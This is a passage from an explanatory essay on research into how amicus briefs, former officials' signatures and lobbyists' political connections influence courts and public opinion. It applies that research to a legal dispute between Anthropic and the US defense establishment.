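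A citation is much better evidence of influence when the amicus asked for something the parties had not. In Mapp v. Ohio (1961), the Supreme Court overruled one of its own precedents and barred state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence. Only an amicus, the American Civil Liberties Union, had urged it to overrule that precedent. Such cases are rare because the Court generally won't address a question that only an amicus has raised. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, complained in 1997 that most of the amicus briefs he had read in sixteen years just repeated the arguments of the side they supported.

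Kearney and Merrill cautiously concluded that their results fit the legal theory best. The results can't show that the briefs caused the wins, because amici choose their cases. Lawyers and interest groups may prefer to join the side they expect to win, or may file only in cases that look close. Parties also recruit amici. *Retooling the Amicus Machine* describes a survey by law professors Allison Orr Larsen and Neal Devins in which lawyers who regularly appear before the Supreme Court said they ask for supporting briefs. A party that can organise a good set of amici probably has good lawyers, and might have won without the briefs.

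Mann and Fronk (2022) partly update these results in *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making*, which covers 386 cases and about 4,500 amicus filings from the terms that began between 2013 and 2018. They found that the advantage of briefs for respondents had mostly disappeared. Briefs from academics, think tanks and others with little direct financial motive had a more noticeable effect than briefs from businesses and trade associations.

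Mann and Fronk's finding that disinterested outsiders receive credit is fairly encouraging for former officials, who usually present themselves as having no money at stake. But a judge who doesn't know about an adviser's consulting fees could give that adviser the same credit.

### Whether it matters who signs

The federal government is by far the most successful regular amicus. Kearney and Merrill found that support from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer at the Supreme Court, roughly doubled a petitioner's odds of winning, while support for the respondent cut them by nearly half. Justices and close observers of the office attribute this success to its reputation for stating the law accurately. Former officials may bring some of that reputation with them, but the justices know that a brief from a former Solicitor General is not the position of the United States.

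There is some direct evidence that a well-known name helps get a brief read. *Best Friends?* (Lynch, 2004) surveyed 70 former law clerks, the young lawyers who read briefs for the justices, and 88% said they gave closer attention to briefs by prominent practitioners or academics. The clerks also tended to care more about who had signed a brief than about how many people had. Closer attention doesn't necessarily change a vote, and clerks may misremember why a brief interested them. Because some justices and clerks ignore many briefs altogether, a well-known name may matter most in getting a brief read at all.

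Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013), in *Quality Over Quantity*, tried to measure whether powerful signatories also affect votes. They drew a network of organisations that had signed Supreme Court briefs together and gave each a score for every decade. The score of organisation *i*, written *x*ᵢ, comes from the equation

λ*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if organisations *i* and *j* have signed a brief together and 0 if they haven't, and λ is a constant that the network determines. An organisation therefore scores highly if it signs with others that also score highly. The National Wildlife Federation is among the most powerful organisations on several such measures, and the Beer Institute is among the least.

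They then estimated how the highest-scoring organisation on each side of each case from 1946 to 2001 affected individual justices' votes, controlling for the justice's ideology, the parties' resources, the Solicitor General's position and other influences. When the liberal side had at least three more briefs than the conservative side, the scores made no clear difference. In the other cases, which included about 39,500 votes, a large increase in the conservative side's score lowered the chance of a liberal vote by about 3 percentage points, and the same increase on the liberal side raised it by about 1 point.

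These effects are small compared with that of a justice's ideology, where a comparable change moved the chance of a liberal vote by about 30 points. But the averages hide a larger difference between justices. As the liberal side's score went from its lowest to its highest, a fairly liberal justice's chance of voting for that side rose from 74% to 83%, while a fairly conservative justice's chance fell from 46% to 39%. Powerful conservative organisations did not have a similar negative effect on liberal justices' votes.

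If conservative judges react like this to individuals too, a famous Democrat's signature could lose a litigant votes, and lawyers have a good reason to look for Republicans. The former national security officials who supported Anthropic included many Republicans, but they still lost the votes of both Katsas and Rao. The study can't show whether the Republican names helped, because it scored organisations by their history of signing together. Peter Keisler's reputation among conservative lawyers comes from his career, so such a score would not reflect it.

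### Facts that nobody has tested

Retired officers mostly offer courts facts and predictions about the military, and courts have weak ways of checking them. Trial witnesses testify under oath and can be cross-examined, but an amicus can make a claim in a brief shortly before the hearing and never answer a question about it. Larsen (2014), in *The Trouble with Amicus Facts*, argues that Supreme Court justices rely on such claims too readily and often cite the brief itself rather than the underlying source for a fact. She also found that the parties did not adequately check these claims.

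Some amicus briefs rely on poor sources. *Dodgy Data From Amicus Briefs Influencing The Supreme Court* (Today's General Counsel, 2014) summarises a New York Times report that the Court cited amicus briefs for factual claims 124 times between 2008 and 2013. Some recent briefs had relied on blog posts, emails, or research that the amicus had paid for.

The Grutter brief shows why the problem is hard to fix. Nobody can easily run an experiment on whether a less diverse officer corps would fight worse, so a court has to rely on the judgement of experienced people or on very indirect evidence. Lawyers did get to question witnesses about the claim at the Naval Academy's trial, 21 years after O'Connor had accepted it, and the judge found it convincing. So an untested claim can turn out to be well supported, but the Supreme Court had no good way to know in 2003 whether this one was.

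The retired officers in San Francisco made a similar prediction about military readiness, and Lin called it credible without hearing any of them testify. Her order of 12 March allowed the parties to respond to the amici in writing, but that is a weaker check than cross-examination, especially when the parties have only a few days and more important things to argue about.

### Trial and appeals courts

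Most of this research is about the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases and gets many more amicus briefs than other courts. Lin was a single trial judge who had sworn statements and internal Pentagon documents to work from. A judge in that position needs an outsider's facts less than a justice does when deciding a broad question years later.

Claudia De Palma and Karen Lindell collected twenty years of records on amicus filings in trial courts and examined 558 briefs from cases that began in 2019, according to Temple Law. The briefs appeared most often in disputes over the actions of government agencies and in requests for preliminary injunctions and similar orders. Anthropic's case in San Francisco involved both, so the former officials who wrote to Lin did so in the kind of case where such briefs are most common. The study does not measure whether the briefs change rulings.

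Among studies of appeals courts, *Interested in the Law* (Black, 2018) found that the amount of information in amicus briefs mattered more to judges than the type of group that filed them. On that evidence, Anthropic would have gained more from a brief with new facts than from one signed by a former CIA director.

In *Judges and Friends*, Collins and Martinek found that a brief's effect depended on the appeals judge's ideology. According to Box-Steffensmeier and her colleagues' summary of the results, conservative appeals judges responded favourably to larger numbers of briefs from either side. This is hard to reconcile with the conservative justices' reaction to powerful liberal organisations, but the two studies could both be right, because one counted briefs and the other scored the organisations behind them. It is unclear from these studies whether a lawyer in Washington should recruit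 another retired general.

Researchers can also look for influence in an opinion's wording. Collins, Corley and Hamner (2015), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, used plagiarism-detection software to find language that justices had taken from briefs. This method can detect borrowing that a judge doesn't acknowledge, and it would easily have found "attempted corporate murder" in Lin's opinion. But Lin borrowed Ball's phrase while declining to rule on his property argument, so copied words are not always evidence that a judge has accepted the idea.

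### Generals and public opinion

Former officials also try to influence the public, hoping that politicians will follow. Experiments are much better than court records for studying this, because researchers can choose at random who hears the message. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) ran several survey experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews. They told some people what senior military leaders thought about a question before asking it, and compared their answers with those of people who weren't told. They found that senior officers could "nudge" opinion under certain conditions.

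In an earlier survey, published by the think tank CNAS (2013), the same researchers asked 5,500 American adults in the summer of 2012 about using force abroad. Hearing that the military opposed an operation reduced support for it by 7 percentage points, while hearing that the military favoured it raised support by only 3. Republicans responded most to the military's views.

These findings may not carry over to the Anthropic dispute, even though retired officers who criticise a Republican administration would be giving the more powerful kind of message to the more receptive party. The respondents heard about senior military leaders in general and were asked about using force, on which officers have obvious expertise. In the dispute, retired officers were contradicting a Republican defense secretary about a software contract, and Republicans who saw the argument in the news would also have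 heard from Hegseth and Trump.

Former officials' influence on public opinion probably depends on how polarised the issue is. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine survey experiments on international issues, including climate change and the rise of China. On the least polarised issues, almost any expert could shift opinion, even one from the other party. On the most polarised issues, people responded only to messages attributed to a party.

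Some AI disputes are more partisan than others. Republicans disagreed with one another over state AI laws in 2025, so a former adviser from either party had a reasonable chance of being heard. Trump made the Anthropic dispute more partisan when he called the company "radical left". That may have made Ball's Republican background more useful to Democrats who already agreed with him than to Republicans who might have changed their minds.

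Survey experiments also measure opinion moments after people read the message. A senator won't necessarily notice a 7-point change, or care about it if voters have forgotten the issue by the next election. Bannon's campaign against the AI moratorium worked through a much smaller group of people angry enough to contact their senators, and surveys of average opinion are not designed to detect that kind of influence.

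### The price of a connection

People pay former officials partly for their contacts and partly for their skill, and the two are hard to separate. A powerful senator may have hired a staffer for their unusual ability, in which case the staffer would have made a good lobbyist even without knowing any senators. Simply comparing well-connected lobbyists with others would therefore attribute some of the effect of skill to contacts.

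Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found a neat way around this. They followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator and looked at what happened to their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyist is just as skilled the day after the senator leaves as the day before, but has lost a contact in the Senate. In simplified form, the comparison is

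effect of the contact = (change in revenue when the senator leaves) − (change over the same period for lobbyists whose senators stay)

The first term removes fixed differences in skill between lobbyists, because it compares each lobbyist with themselves at an earlier time. The second removes the effect of industry-wide changes, such as a busy year in Congress.

Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* estimates the loss at $177,000 and reports that revenue had not recovered several years later. The loss was larger for lobbyists connected to members of the committees that control taxes and spending, as one would expect if clients were paying for access to power.

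These lobbyists' revenue dropped when the senators left office and had not been falling unusually before then, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This makes it less likely that the drop had another cause, such as clients leaving because the senator's whole party was becoming weaker, which could also have lost the senator the election. Revenue also dropped sharply in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, which clients could hardly have planned for.

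The result is strong evidence that contacts are worth money and that their value depends on the contact staying in power. But the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue. Some of that must have come from skill and knowledge of procedure, and some from their other contacts, so the 24% drop does not measure the value of everyone a former official knows.

An AI adviser's White House contacts could lose value even faster than contacts in the Senate, because senators serve six-year terms, while responsibility for AI in the White House changed hands twice in 2026. But a retired senator can no longer vote, whereas an official who leaves one government post often takes another, as Sacks did, and may then be almost as useful to know.

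The study measures what clients paid, so it doesn't directly measure the influence they got in return. A company might pay a former staffer to arrange meetings that change nothing. Clients could overestimate the value of such meetings for years, though the amounts involved give them a reason to check.

The data also cover only lobbyists registered under a 1995 disclosure law, as Draca explains in later work on people who may be avoiding registration. A former adviser who mostly writes policy papers for an AI company, while colleagues call officials, may never have to register.
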